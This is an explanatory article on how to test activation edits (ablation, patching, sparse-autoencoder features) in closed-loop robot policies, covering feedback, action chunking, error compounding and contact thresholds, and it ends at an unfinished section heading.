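# Closed-Loop Causal Testing of Interventions on Continuous-Control Policies

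## Feedback policies and activation interventions

A robot policy is a program, today usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions at each time step. Each action moves the robot, which changes the next observation, and the policy uses that observation to compute its next action. Engineers call this a closed loop. Locomotion policies keep a legged robot upright and moving, using inputs such as joint angles, body rotation and a commanded speed. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy starts from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs motions for a robot arm. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines five VLA policies and one language-free policy, ranging from 80 million to 7 billion parameters.

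Training sets the weights of such a network without anyone specifying what each part does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains networks by their internal computations, find out what a part does by changing the numbers it produces and observing what happens. They developed this method largely on language models, where one input gives one answer. In a robot, the change affects the robot's actions, which in turn affect the network's later inputs.

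### The loop in two equations

Let xₜ be the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, oₜ the observation that the sensors take from that state, and mₜ any memory that the policy carries from one step to the next. Then

(aₜ, mₜ₊₁) = π(oₜ, mₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ)

where π is the policy, aₜ its action and f the physics, simulated or real. The next observation comes from xₜ₊₁, so an action can influence every later input. For a policy without memory, m drops out.

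A rollout is one full run of the loop, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. The success rate is the share of rollouts that meet the task's criterion. An open-loop calculation uses only the upper equation. A researcher feeds recorded observations to the policy and reads the actions it outputs without executing them.

### One cycle of a walking robot

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, specify the full feedback loop for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The network receives 82 numbers fifty times a second: the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's angular velocity, the commanded velocity and turn rate, the position and speed of all 29 joints, and the network's own 15 previous outputs. This observation omits the robot's speed over the ground, so it does not capture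 the full state. The network combines the observation with a memory of 3,609 values, updates the memory and emits 15 new outputs, twelve for the leg joints and three for the waist.

Software then clips and scales each output and adds an offset. The result is a target angle, which a servo at the joint converts into a torque:

torque = kₚ · (target − angle) − k_d · joint speed

The constants kₚ and k_d set how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it damps motion. The physics simulator advances in one-millisecond steps, so each target stays fixed for twenty steps while the torque keeps changing. Then the sensors measure the new state and the cycle repeats, for a total of 600 cycles in a twelve-second rollout.

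The servo is thus a fast feedback loop outside the network. A change made inside the network at one step can affect the next step physically, by changing how the body moves. It can also affect the next step without any physics, through the memory and through the previous outputs that form part of the next input.

### One cycle of a robot arm

A VLA policy usually closes the loop less often. *π0* (2024) describes one that takes two or three camera images, an instruction and the joint angles. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters processes the images and text. A separate module with 300 million parameters, the action expert, generates the motor commands in action chunks, each consisting of 50 consecutive actions predicted together.

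On robots that run at 50 Hz, the arm carries out 25 of those actions, half a second of motion, before the policy runs again on new images. On the 20 Hz arms it carries out 16, which takes 0.8 seconds. Computing a chunk takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. The policy runs open loop while the arm carries out these actions, so if a cup slips 0.1 seconds in, the 50 Hz robot has no new chunk for another 0.4 seconds. An edit to a single policy call therefore affects half a second of movement on the 50 Hz robots, whereas in the humanoid a single call sets the targets for 20 milliseconds.

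The successor model, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), passes the targets to simple servos of the same general kind as the humanoid's, with no trajectory planner or collision check in between. *π∗0.6* (2025) keeps the chunks and the 50 Hz rate but enlarges the action expert to 860 million parameters.

### How a network produces continuous actions

Both robots use continuous actions, which are lists of real numbers, such as joint angles, that can take any value within a range. The π0.5 policy outputs 18 or 19 of these numbers per time step, depending on the robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, compares the three main ways VLA designers get a network to output such numbers.

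With **action tokens**, the designer divides the range of each number in an action into bins, and the network predicts a bin the way a language model predicts a word. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenVLA, a widely studied open policy, represents each action as seven tokens with 256 bins each. The bin width limits precision, and a long chunk of actions needs many tokens, which the model normally generates one after another. A newer tokenizer, FAST, shortens the sequence by storing the chunk as a few frequency components.

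**Direct regression** outputs the action values in one pass, and training penalises their distance from the demonstrated action. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, works this way. The method can fail when several different actions would be right. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path hits the obstacle. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) states that simple regression heads tend to learn such a mean. OpenVLA-OFT penalises absolute error, which is minimised by the median rather than the mean, but a single output still cannot represent two separate options.

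**Diffusion and flow matching** start from random noise and turn it into a chunk step by step. In flow matching, training blends a demonstrated chunk A with noise ε, in the proportion τA + (1 − τ)ε, and the network learns to output the direction A − ε, which leads from the noise to the demonstration. At run time the π0 policy begins with pure noise at τ = 0 and takes ten steps of the form

A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o)

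where v is the direction that the network computes from the current noisy chunk and the observation. Diffusion policies also remove noise gradually, generally in more steps.

Generating actions with diffusion or flow takes more computation than one-shot regression but can represent a richer set of actions, as *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) notes in its comparison of action heads. Early VLA policies predicted tokens, while more recent ones use diffusion or flow generators, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026). Some combine the two. For example, Black and colleagues pretrain on tokens and add a flow-matching expert afterwards.

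In the π0 design, the vision-language part processes the observation once per call, while the action expert runs ten times. An activation edited at a single location in the expert therefore takes ten successive values before the arm receives a command. The output also depends on the starting noise, so two calls on the same observation can produce different action chunks even without an edit, unless the experimenter fixes the random seed.

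### Ablation, patching and SAE features

An activation is a number or vector that the network computes between its input and output. A hook is code that reads or replaces activations at a chosen layer while the policy runs.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, an average, or its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Roboticists often use the word differently. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) trained five extra policies from scratch, each with one group of actions held at a neutral value, so that the remaining groups could adapt to its absence. This kind of experiment measures whether a policy can learn to do without a part,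 whereas ablation in the interpretability sense leaves the weights unchanged and tests how the trained network uses the part.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations recorded in another, called the donor run. This gives the researcher more control than zeroing a layer, which removes everything the layer carries. If the donor run differs in one respect, patching ideally changes only that respect. Grant and colleagues extend the method from a single forward pass to whole episodes by recording a policy's activations throughout one successful rollout and writing them into another rollout step by step.

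Both methods need a unit to edit, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a different unit. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

z = TopK(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + c

Here E, D, b and c are learned, and TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the difference between the reconstruction ĥ and h. Each column of D is a feature, and the matching entry of z gives its strength at that moment. For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues expand vectors of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, with about 64 active at a time. To silence a feature, a researcher sets its entry in z to zero and writes the change back into the network, which has its own pitfalls.

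### How language-model researchers score a patch

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the usual patching procedure by asking which parts of a model retrieve a landmark's location.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in".
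3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

A language model assigns every possible next token a score, its logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The researcher takes the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", writes LD for this difference, and computes

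effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Suppose the difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 after the patch. The effect is then 6/8, or 0.75, and the component carries much of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits to the probability of "Paris" because components add to logits roughly linearly. Raising a logit by two can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The subtraction also cancels contributions that favour both cities equally, such as those from a component that detects that a place name should follow. However, a patch that only damages the model may lower the "Rome" logit and so look like a partial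 success. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary to keep it.

The logit difference is still used, for example in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), a study of vision-language models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies the single-pass procedure to robot policies and replaces the answer with a numerical measure of the policy's output. This can identify which components alter the policy's output on a given input, but it doesn't show what the robot would go on to do.

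### What the procedure takes for granted

A running robot policy lacks the three things this way of scoring a patch relies on: a fixed input, a meaningful discrete output, and an effect that is complete after one pass.

The researcher chooses the Colosseum prompt, and patching cannot change it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes patching as an interchange intervention, which fixes chosen variables of a causal model at the values they would have had under a different input. The experimenter sets the inputs, and most of the paper's examples are acyclic, meaning that no variable influences itself through others. Unrolling a robot's feedback loop over time also gives an acyclic model, but the experimenter then sets only the starting conditions. Every observation after the first edited action may depend on the edit, and the edited and unedited runs soon receive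 different inputs.

A knee target that moves by 0.03 radians is neither right nor wrong by itself, whereas anyone can check an answer such as "Paris". Jin and colleagues point out that a change in action alone is not enough to distinguish noise from a meaningful effect. Discrete action tokens, such as OpenVLA's, do not solve this, because a bin number gives no more information about the task than the angle it stands for.

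In the landmark example, the measurement ends once the model has scored the next token. A language model writing a longer text also feeds its own output back in, but the standard example stops at one token. A robot must take many further actions before we can tell whether it has grasped a cup, and feedback during those actions may cancel or magnify the disturbance. *Physical AI* makes the same point about evaluation in general, arguing that error on recorded actions cannot establish closed-loop behaviour because it does not cover the states that the running policy visits. Grant and colleagues therefore treat rollouts as the ground truth for any claim about mechanism.

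Even a rollout with a clear outcome needs interpreting. Guan and colleagues set all 3,609 memory values of their walking controller to zero before every policy call. The intact controller had succeeded in 19 of 21 test conditions, but the edited one failed in all 21, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds. The deployed controller therefore depends on its memory mechanism. But the edit removed both the stored values and the interactions among them, as Guan and colleagues note, so we cannot tell from the failures which of the two mattered. The controller also starts every rollout with an empty memory but never has one in mid-stride in normal operation, and some of the damage may come from that unfamiliar combination. The same difficulty arises whenever an activation edit is used to identify the cause of a robot's behaviour, in a walking robot or an arm.

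## Why the change in one action does not predict the rollout

An activation edit first changes one action, and a researcher can measure that change without running the robot. The later effects depend on feedback, because the policy may observe the resulting deviation and correct it, or each step may enlarge it. Either can happen in a robot whose state is a single number, depending on which part of its policy the researcher removes.

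### Two ablations in a one-dimensional loop

Let x be the lean of a body, in radians, which the policy should keep at zero. The physics and the policy are

x′ = 1.4x + u

u = −(0.6 + 0.3)x

where x′ is the lean one step later. With no action at all, the lean grows by 40% per step. Two units in the network supply the correction, one with a gain of 0.6 and the other with a gain of 0.3. Putting the policy into the physics gives x′ = (1.4 − 0.9)x = 0.5x, so the intact loop halves any error at every step.

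Zeroing the 0.3 unit changes the factor to 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so the robot still recovers, but more slowly. Zeroing the 0.6 unit changes the factor to 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, so the lean grows by 10% per step. Over 100 steps, it grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

A one-step probe, which applies the edit to a single policy call at a recorded state, gives little indication of how the rollout will end. At x = 0.01 the intact policy outputs −0.009. Removing the 0.3 unit changes that output by 0.003, and removing the 0.6 unit changes it by 0.006. The second change is only twice the first, but in the rollout the robot stays upright without the 0.3 unit and falls without the 0.6 unit.

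The two measurements disagree because the change in the action is proportional to the gain that the edit removes, while the rollout depends on whether the remaining gain exceeds 0.4, as it must to bring the factor below 1. The gain can also be too high. An edit that triples both units gives a factor of 1.4 − 2.7 = −1.3, and the robot swings from side to side with growing amplitude.

The length of the rollout matters too. Suppose a lean of more than 1 radian counts as a fall. The robot without its 0.6 unit starts with a lean of 0.01 radians and falls at step 49, just under a second into a 50 Hz rollout. After 20 steps the lean is still only 0.07 radians, so a 20-step rollout would miss the fall.

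In this example, the surviving unit compensates without changing how it works. After the 0.3 unit is zeroed, the 0.6 unit still multiplies x by −0.6, but it contributes more in total because x stays larger for longer. (Later layers of a network can also make up for an edit within a single pass, which is a separate mechanism.) If the network had two 0.6 units instead of the unequal pair, zeroing either would give a factor of 0.8 and zeroing both would give 1.4. Ablating one unit at a time would then suggest that neither was needed.

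### Constant offsets and integral action

Some edits push the action the same way at every step, whatever the state. Replacing an activation with its average can do this, and so can the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder. Call the push d and the loop's factor f, so that x′ = fx + d. Starting from zero, the lean is d after one step, d(1 + f) after two and d(1 + f + f²) after three. For f between 0 and 1 the sum settles at the value where x = fx + d, which is

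x = d / (1 − f)

The error therefore settles at 2d in the intact loop and at 5d in the loop without the 0.3 unit. With f = 1.1, the error never settles because the sum keeps growing.

The table compares the edits from a starting lean of 0.01, with an offset of d = 0.02.

| Edit | Change in the first action | Factor per step | Lean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
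| Zero the 0.3 unit | 0.003 | 0.8 | practically 0 |
| Zero the 0.6 unit | 0.006 | 1.1 | 138 (the robot fell long before) |
| Add 0.02 to every action | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The offset changes the first action more than either ablation does, and the robot ends up leaning by about two degrees. The difference between the final actions of the edited and unedited runs can even have the opposite sign to the edit. At rest with a lean of 2d, the two units contribute −1.8d and the edit contributes +d, so the total action is −0.8d, whereas the unedited robot at rest outputs 0.

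A policy with memory can eventually cancel the offset completely. Suppose it also keeps a running total m of past errors, with m′ = m + x, and subtracts 0.1m from its action (integral action). The total stops changing only when x is zero, so the only resting state has zero lean. The lean peaks at 1.65d on the third step and then returns to zero, while the memory settles at 10d, which cancels the offset exactly. The final lean and action match those of the unedited run, and only the memory and the first few steps differ.

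This is a standard result in control theory. Stanford's lecture notes *Integral action* list zero steady-state effect from a constant disturbance as a benefit of integral action, in contrast to purely proportional control, such as the two-unit policy above. MIT's *Integral Feedback* adds the necessary condition that the loop with the extra state must be stable. The result also depends on where the researcher makes the edit. If the researcher adds d to the running total's update instead of to the action, the total stops changing at x = −d, and the steady-state offset returns.

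Recurrent controllers such as the fly-inspired one have memory that could serve this purpose, but whether a given network uses it that way has to be tested. Still, a null result at the end of a rollout is weak evidence that an edited component does nothing, since the feedback loop may have compensated for the edit.

### The performance difference lemma

An identity from reinforcement learning gives the exact relation between changed actions and changed outcomes. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, call the identity's central quantity the advantage. If each step of a rollout earns a reward, the return is the sum of those rewards, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

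- V(s), the value, is the return that the original policy expects from state s.
- Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a once in state s and the original policy acts from then on.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, or what that single action gains or loses.

The performance difference lemma then reads

return(edited) − return(original) = 1/(1 − γ) · average of A(s, a)

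The advantages are those of the original policy, averaged over the states that the *edited* policy visits and the actions it takes there, with later visits weighted less.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. At step t of an edited rollout, the advantage equals, on average, the reward plus γV(next state) minus V(current state). When these terms are multiplied by γᵗ and added up over the steps, every value except the first cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is therefore the return of the edited rollout minus V(starting state), which is the difference in question.

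The scalar robot shows how much the choice of states can matter. Let the penalty at each step be x². The original policy halves the lean at each step, so the total penalty from x is x²(1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = (4/3)x². Removing the 0.3 unit for one step leaves the robot at 0.8x instead of 0.5x, which adds (4/3)(0.64 − 0.25)x² = 0.52x² to the total. Removing the 0.6 unit instead leaves it at 1.1x and adds 1.28x². The corresponding advantages are −0.52x² and −1.28x².

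Summed over the states of an unedited rollout from x = 0.01, the predicted extra cost is 0.00007 for the loss of the 0.3 unit and about two and a half times as much, 0.00017, for the loss of the 0.6 unit. The same advantage formula, summed over the states that the edited robot actually reaches, gives 0.00014 for the 0.3 unit. For the 0.6 unit, it gives about 116,000 when the edit is active for 100 steps and the original policy is then restored. (This ignores the fall, which would end a real run much earlier.) The sums over the unedited rollout are therefore too low by a factor of two for the 0.3 unit and nearly 700 million for the 0.6 unit.

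Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch and work out when recorded states are good enough. If the edited policy chooses the action with probability α at each step and the original policy chooses it otherwise, then for small α the change in return is α/(1 − γ) times the edited policy's average advantage over the *original* policy's states, plus terms of order α². For larger α, their guarantee subtracts a penalty from that average. The penalty depends on ε, the largest absolute value of the edited policy's average advantage at any state. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of roughly 100 steps, the penalty already reaches about ε when one action in a hundred comes from the edited policy. An ablation that stays on throughout has α = 1, which raises the penalty to 1.98ε. The recorded average can never exceed ε, so the guarantee can't show that such an ablation improves return. This is a worst-case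 bound, and many edits will behave better, but it supports using recorded states only for rare, isolated edits.

In practice, a one-step probe usually does not give the advantages either. It measures only how much the action changes. Finding how much that change lowers the return, even at one recorded state, requires running the robot onward from that state.

Robot-arm experiments also show a gap between action-prediction error and task success. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, 2026) trained diffusion policies on the 90 simulated tasks in LIBERO-90. They compared policies that choose each action from the current camera view with policies that use an older view. For each task, they measured how much better the older view predicted the demonstrator's actions on held-out recordings, and how much executing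 chunks of ten actions raised the success rate. There was little correlation between these two improvements. On several tasks, the prediction errors were nearly equal but the success rates differed widely.

One of their tasks shows how an average over a recording can hide a large error at the decisive moment. A robot must reach down to a drawer handle, grasp it and pull. The human demonstrators paused for several steps at the handle, and if a policy receives only the current view, its input does not show how long it has waited. On a held-out demonstration, this policy's prediction error matched the delayed policy's almost everywhere except around step 80, where the pause occurs. In rollouts, it left the demonstrated path at the pause and performed poorly from the unfamiliar states it then reached.

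### Exponential growth from small imitation errors

The scalar robot fell because its edited loop was unstable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a loop can be unstable even when the physics is stable and the network is well-behaved.

In their setting, a learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each from an expert that controls a continuous system. The learner does not know the physics and cannot practise or ask for more data. It returns a policy. The policy's error on the expert's states is the gap between its actions and the expert's at the states in the demonstrations. Its execution error is the extra cost when it runs on its own. The physics and the expert are deterministic and smooth. The system is also stable, in that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with the expert in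 control and with no feedback.

Even so, there are families of such problems in which a learner can bring the error on the expert's states down to the order of some small ε, while every learner that returns a "simple" policy has, on at least one problem in the family, an execution error of at least

constant · min(1.05ᴴ · ε, cap)

A simple policy here has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness is the same in every state. The cap depends on how steep and how curved the policy is allowed to be. 1.05ᴴ is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The result applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning.

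A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the physics is x′ = ±1.4x + u, and the learner does not know the sign. Near zero, a smooth memoryless policy acts like u = kx. With k = −0.9 and a plus sign, each step multiplies x by 0.5, as in the intact loop above. With a minus sign, the same policy multiplies x by −2.3. Whatever k the learner picks, x grows in magnitude by a factor of at least 1.4 per step in one of the two systems. The full proof uses two-dimensional systems that are each stable without control input. The demonstrations show motion along only one direction, in which the two systems look identical, so they contain no information about the feedback needed in the other direction. A small error then pushes the robot into that other direction.

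The problem is worse if the physics is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues show that for suitable high-dimensional systems the growth can reach 2ᴴ, up to a constant cap, for any learner and any kind of policy. A standing humanoid is unstable in this sense because it topples if its controller stops reacting.

#### Why discrete actions behave differently

A policy that chooses among a few discrete actions can match the expert exactly most of the time, and each exact match keeps it on the expert's path. Earlier work that Simchowitz and colleagues review shows that the total error then grows at most polynomially with the horizon, and in some settings not at all. With continuous actions, an exact match practically never happens. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 from n noiseless samples, where the typical error shrinks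 like 1/n but the probability of being exactly right stays at zero. Binning the actions, as OpenVLA does, does not remove the problem, because the rounding error can itself compound.

#### How chunking and diffusion escape the bound

Simchowitz and colleagues show that their lower-bound construction fails if the policy lacks any one of the three features of a simple policy. In the example with the unknown sign, a policy can alternate between u = −1.4x and u = +1.4x. One of the two cancels the physics exactly, so the error is gone within two steps. Choosing between them at random also removes the error with high probability, since the chance that it remains halves at every step. A policy whose response switches abruptly with the size of x can remove the error without randomness or a clock.

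Action chunks break the no-memory condition because the later actions in a chunk depend on an old observation. The randomness in a diffusion policy's actions can also vary with the state. In simulations on the hard stable system, ordinary behaviour cloning, which fits the demonstrated actions by supervised learning, did worst. Diffusion did better, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight did better still. Random actions beat all the learned policies in the long run, because the system settles by itself when nothing feeds errors back into it. As the ordinary policy trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its rollout performance worsened, so choosing a checkpoint by that error would have selected a worse policy.

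#### What carries over to an activation edit

The theorem is about imitation error, the difference between an expert and a policy learned from that expert's demonstrations, and it shows only that bad cases exist. An activation experiment involves no learner, and the theorem does not imply that the effect of a typical ablation will compound, let alone at 1.05 per step.

The comparison of errors does carry over, with the original policy as the expert and the edited policy as the learner. Even in a stable system, an edited policy that differs only slightly from the original at every state the original visits can still go somewhere else entirely when it runs. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that stable physics and a stable expert loop do not guarantee that the learned policy's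 loop is stable. Likewise, stable physics and a stable original loop do not guarantee that the edited policy's loop is stable.

There is also a positive result. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the *learned* policy's own loop is stable, with disturbances shrinking by a factor ρ per step, its execution error is at most

C/(1 − ρ) · (2 + L) · (action error on the expert's states)

where C is a constant of the system and L is the largest rate at which the policy's action changes with the state. The 1/(1 − ρ) is the same term that turned an offset d into 2d or 5d. So small action changes at recorded states do guarantee a small effect, provided that the edited loop is stable. A researcher who has not run the edited policy has usually not established that.

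### How quickly errors grow in manipulation

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measures how single errors grow on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At a given state, Goyal adds a random error to the movement part of one action, scaled to the policy's typical prediction error. Either the remaining actions then play unchanged, or the policy replans at every step, using the same random draws in the disturbed and undisturbed runs. Goyal fits a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the runs, usually over 24 steps. A slope of λ means that the distance is multiplied by e^λ at each step, a factor like the 0.5 and 1.1 of the scalar robot. A state counts as unstable if the fitted distance at least doubles over the window and as stable if it at least halves, provided the direction is statistically clear.

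When the actions were played blind for 24 steps, between 3% and 31% of states were unstable, depending on the task and the source of the states. At most 5.5% were stable. The rest were neither, mostly because their rates were too small to count as growth or shrinkage (factors between about 0.97 and 1.03). Replanning often removed the growth but rarely turned it into clear shrinkage. Only 3 to 88 states per task were stable under replanning, while hundreds were not.

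When the factor is near 1, an error grows or shrinks only slowly. In the scalar formula, a factor of 0.97 turns a constant offset d into an error that settles at about 33d, so an edit that biases every action could have a large effect even where a single error looks harmless. This extrapolates from single disturbances, and Goyal did not test repeated ones.

Measured instability depends on the number of steps measured. On a task where the arm lifts a cube, 21% of the demonstration states were unstable over 24 steps and 70% over 8 steps. The gap between runs grows quickly at first and then levels off, so a short measurement overstates the long-run growth. In the scalar robot, a short measurement understated the growth because the error began small and kept growing. Neither case supports a general correction from short runs to long ones.

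These figures describe policies trained by imitation, which had few examples of recovery to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues recorded demonstrations for two simulated locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, they added noise to the expert's actions so that the data would show how the expert recovers. Policies cloned from this data performed better. So how well a policy compensates for an edit depends partly on whether its training included the kind of deviation the edit causes.

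### Contact and falling

In the cases so far, the error grows or shrinks smoothly. But thresholds separate success from failure, and near a threshold a very small difference decides the outcome.

Because motors have limits, a robot that leans too far cannot recover. Suppose the scalar robot cannot produce an action larger than 0.5 in either direction. Holding a lean of x steady takes an action of 0.4x, so the robot can recover only from leans below 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. At 1.24, the intact policy applies the maximum action and the lean falls to 1.236, then faster and faster towards zero. At 1.26, the same action leaves the lean at 1.264, and the robot eventually falls over. An edit that shifts the lean from 1.24 to 1.26 therefore makes the robot fall, while the same 0.02 shift near upright vanishes within a few steps.

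Contact creates another kind of threshold. A gripper that closes two millimetres to one side of a handle may fail to grip it, and the drawer then stays shut however well the arm moves. The forces on the arm also change abruptly when it touches something, so the factor that applied in free space no longer applies. In Goyal's data from four tasks with human demonstrations, the median growth rate was lowest for picking up a can and highest for hanging a tool, which requires a precise insertion. Over 24 steps, those rates amount to growth of about 24% and 87%. Goyal cautions that this ordering does not prove that difficulty causes the growth.

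Contact can also erase differences between trajectories. A drawer that slides until it hits its stop ends in the same place whether the arm pulled slightly harder or softer, and Goyal attributes the levelling-off of the separation to the limits of the task's geometry. Measuring the distance between two trajectories therefore does not replace measuring the outcome. An edit that displaces a gripper by three millimetres may leave the success rate unchanged on a task with five millimetres of clearance but sharply reduce it on a task with two.

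### How a chunk delays correction

While a chunk plays, only the physics and the servos act on an error. In the scalar system, an error that appears just after the policy's last observation grows by a factor of 1.4 per step. It grows almost fourfold if the policy observes again after 4 steps, and about 4,500-fold if it observes again after 25, the number of steps π0 executes on a 50 Hz robot. If the physics instead shrank errors by 10% per step, only 7% of the error would remain after 25 steps, and the delay would do no harm.

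Robot arms are often closer to the benign case. Zhang and colleagues argue that a low-level controller which tracks the commanded hand position makes the system the policy controls stable. They prove that, under this condition, executing sufficiently long chunks of actions prevents errors from compounding exponentially. Predicting a chunk and executing only its first action does not give this guarantee. In Goyal's measurements, errors clearly shrank during blind execution from few states, which suggests that the condition rarely holds in its strict form. One possible reason is that the commands are relative movements, which a servo carries out accurately without returning the arm to its earlier path. Servos also don't solve the problem for a walking robot, because they hold the joints near their targets but don't keep the body upright.

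Long action chunks can increase or reduce the effect of an activation edit. If the edit applies to only one policy call, the unedited policy cannot start correcting the error until the chunk ends. If each action is a relative movement and the edit adds one millimetre to each, the hand is 25 millimetres off after 25 actions. If the edit stays on for the entire rollout, long chunks also make the edited policy react to its own errors less often, so a feedback loop that would amplify the edit at every step has fewer chances to do so.

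Lazzati and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of chunking to acting on older observations. The robot has had less time to drift early in a rollout, so an older observation is more likely to resemble the training data. In their analysis of smooth deterministic systems, a single-step policy's error can grow like 2ᴴ over H steps, whereas the error of a policy that executes chunks of k actions grows no faster than (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and chunks of ten, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰. The second limit also applies to a delayed policy, which picks a new action at every step from an observation k steps old. On LIBERO-90, the single-step policy succeeded in 68.9% of rollouts, the best chunked policy in 89.2% and the best delayed policy in 94.0%. On the harder tool-hanging task, the success rates were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%, so delay explains only part of the benefit of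 chunking there. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to the variety of time lags that a chunked policy learns, which makes it act somewhat like an ensemble of predictors.

The number of actions a policy executes before its next observation can change its success rate by tens of percentage points, even if its weights stay the same. This execution length also determines how long an edit's effect goes uncorrected, so an ablation result at one execution length may not hold at another.

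## Choose the edit and check that the hook leaves the policy working

An activation edit consists of a site in the network, the value the hook writes there, and a strength. A poor choice of any of these can make the robot fail for reasons unrelated to the component under test, or make an important component seem unimportant.

### The site

Most VLA policies are transformers, which process input and output as tokens, such as image patches, words or parts of the next action. For each token, the transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. A hook can overwrite the whole stream after a layer or only one block's contribution to it, and researchers may call either edit "zeroing a layer".

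Grant and colleagues zeroed single layers on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. X-VLA, a policy with about 900 million parameters, fell from 88–99% success to 0% whichever layer they zeroed. The smaller SmolVLA still succeeded in 19–77% of rollouts, depending on the suite, compared with 41–88% without the edit. This does not show that SmolVLA is more robust, because the two hooks made different edits. The X-VLA hook erased everything that earlier layers had written to the stream, so Grant and colleagues treat that result as an upper bound on a layer's importance. SmolVLA's code bypasses the usual layer function, so the hook there removed only what one block added.

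Single neurons allow a finer edit, but they are often hard to interpret. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, searched OpenVLA for units that fire almost only when a stated fact is true, such as "the gripper closes next", including on an unseen task. SAE features passed this test, but neurons did not. In policies with a separate action expert, however, some individual activation coordinates did track a direction of motion.

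SAE features have a different weakness in that they depend on the training run. When Jin and colleagues retrained their SAEs with new random seeds, at most two of the five top-ranked features matched between any two runs. The effect of suppressing top-ranked features was more stable. For the π0.5 action expert, the researchers selected the top three features separately in each of three SAEs and zeroed them one at a time, which cut success on one suite by an average of 67 to 89 points, depending on the SAE. Findings about the selection method may therefore hold more widely than findings about one numbered feature, which apply only to the SAE it came from.

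In a recurrent policy, the researcher can also edit the memory. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, set the recurrent state of a simulated four-legged robot to zero. Their less robust controllers kept walking, apparently because they relied more on the sensors, whereas the fly-inspired humanoid controller failed in every run under a similar edit. A brief push to the memory died out within half a stride. It shifted the timing of the gait if it pointed along the memory's current direction of change, but had almost no effect if it pointed across that direction. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports much slower recovery in two video games, where a single disturbance sent the memory on long excursions before it settled.

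Some sites have no effect on the action. The π0.5 action expert reads PaliGemma, the policy's vision-language backbone, through stored vectors called keys and values, which each layer computes from its input. The policy discards the last layer's output, so Jin and colleagues exclude that site. An edit there would leave success unchanged and could be mistaken for evidence that the layer is unimportant. Grant and colleagues found such a site in ACT, their language-free policy, where injecting another task's activations left every action bit-for-bit identical.

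### The replacement value

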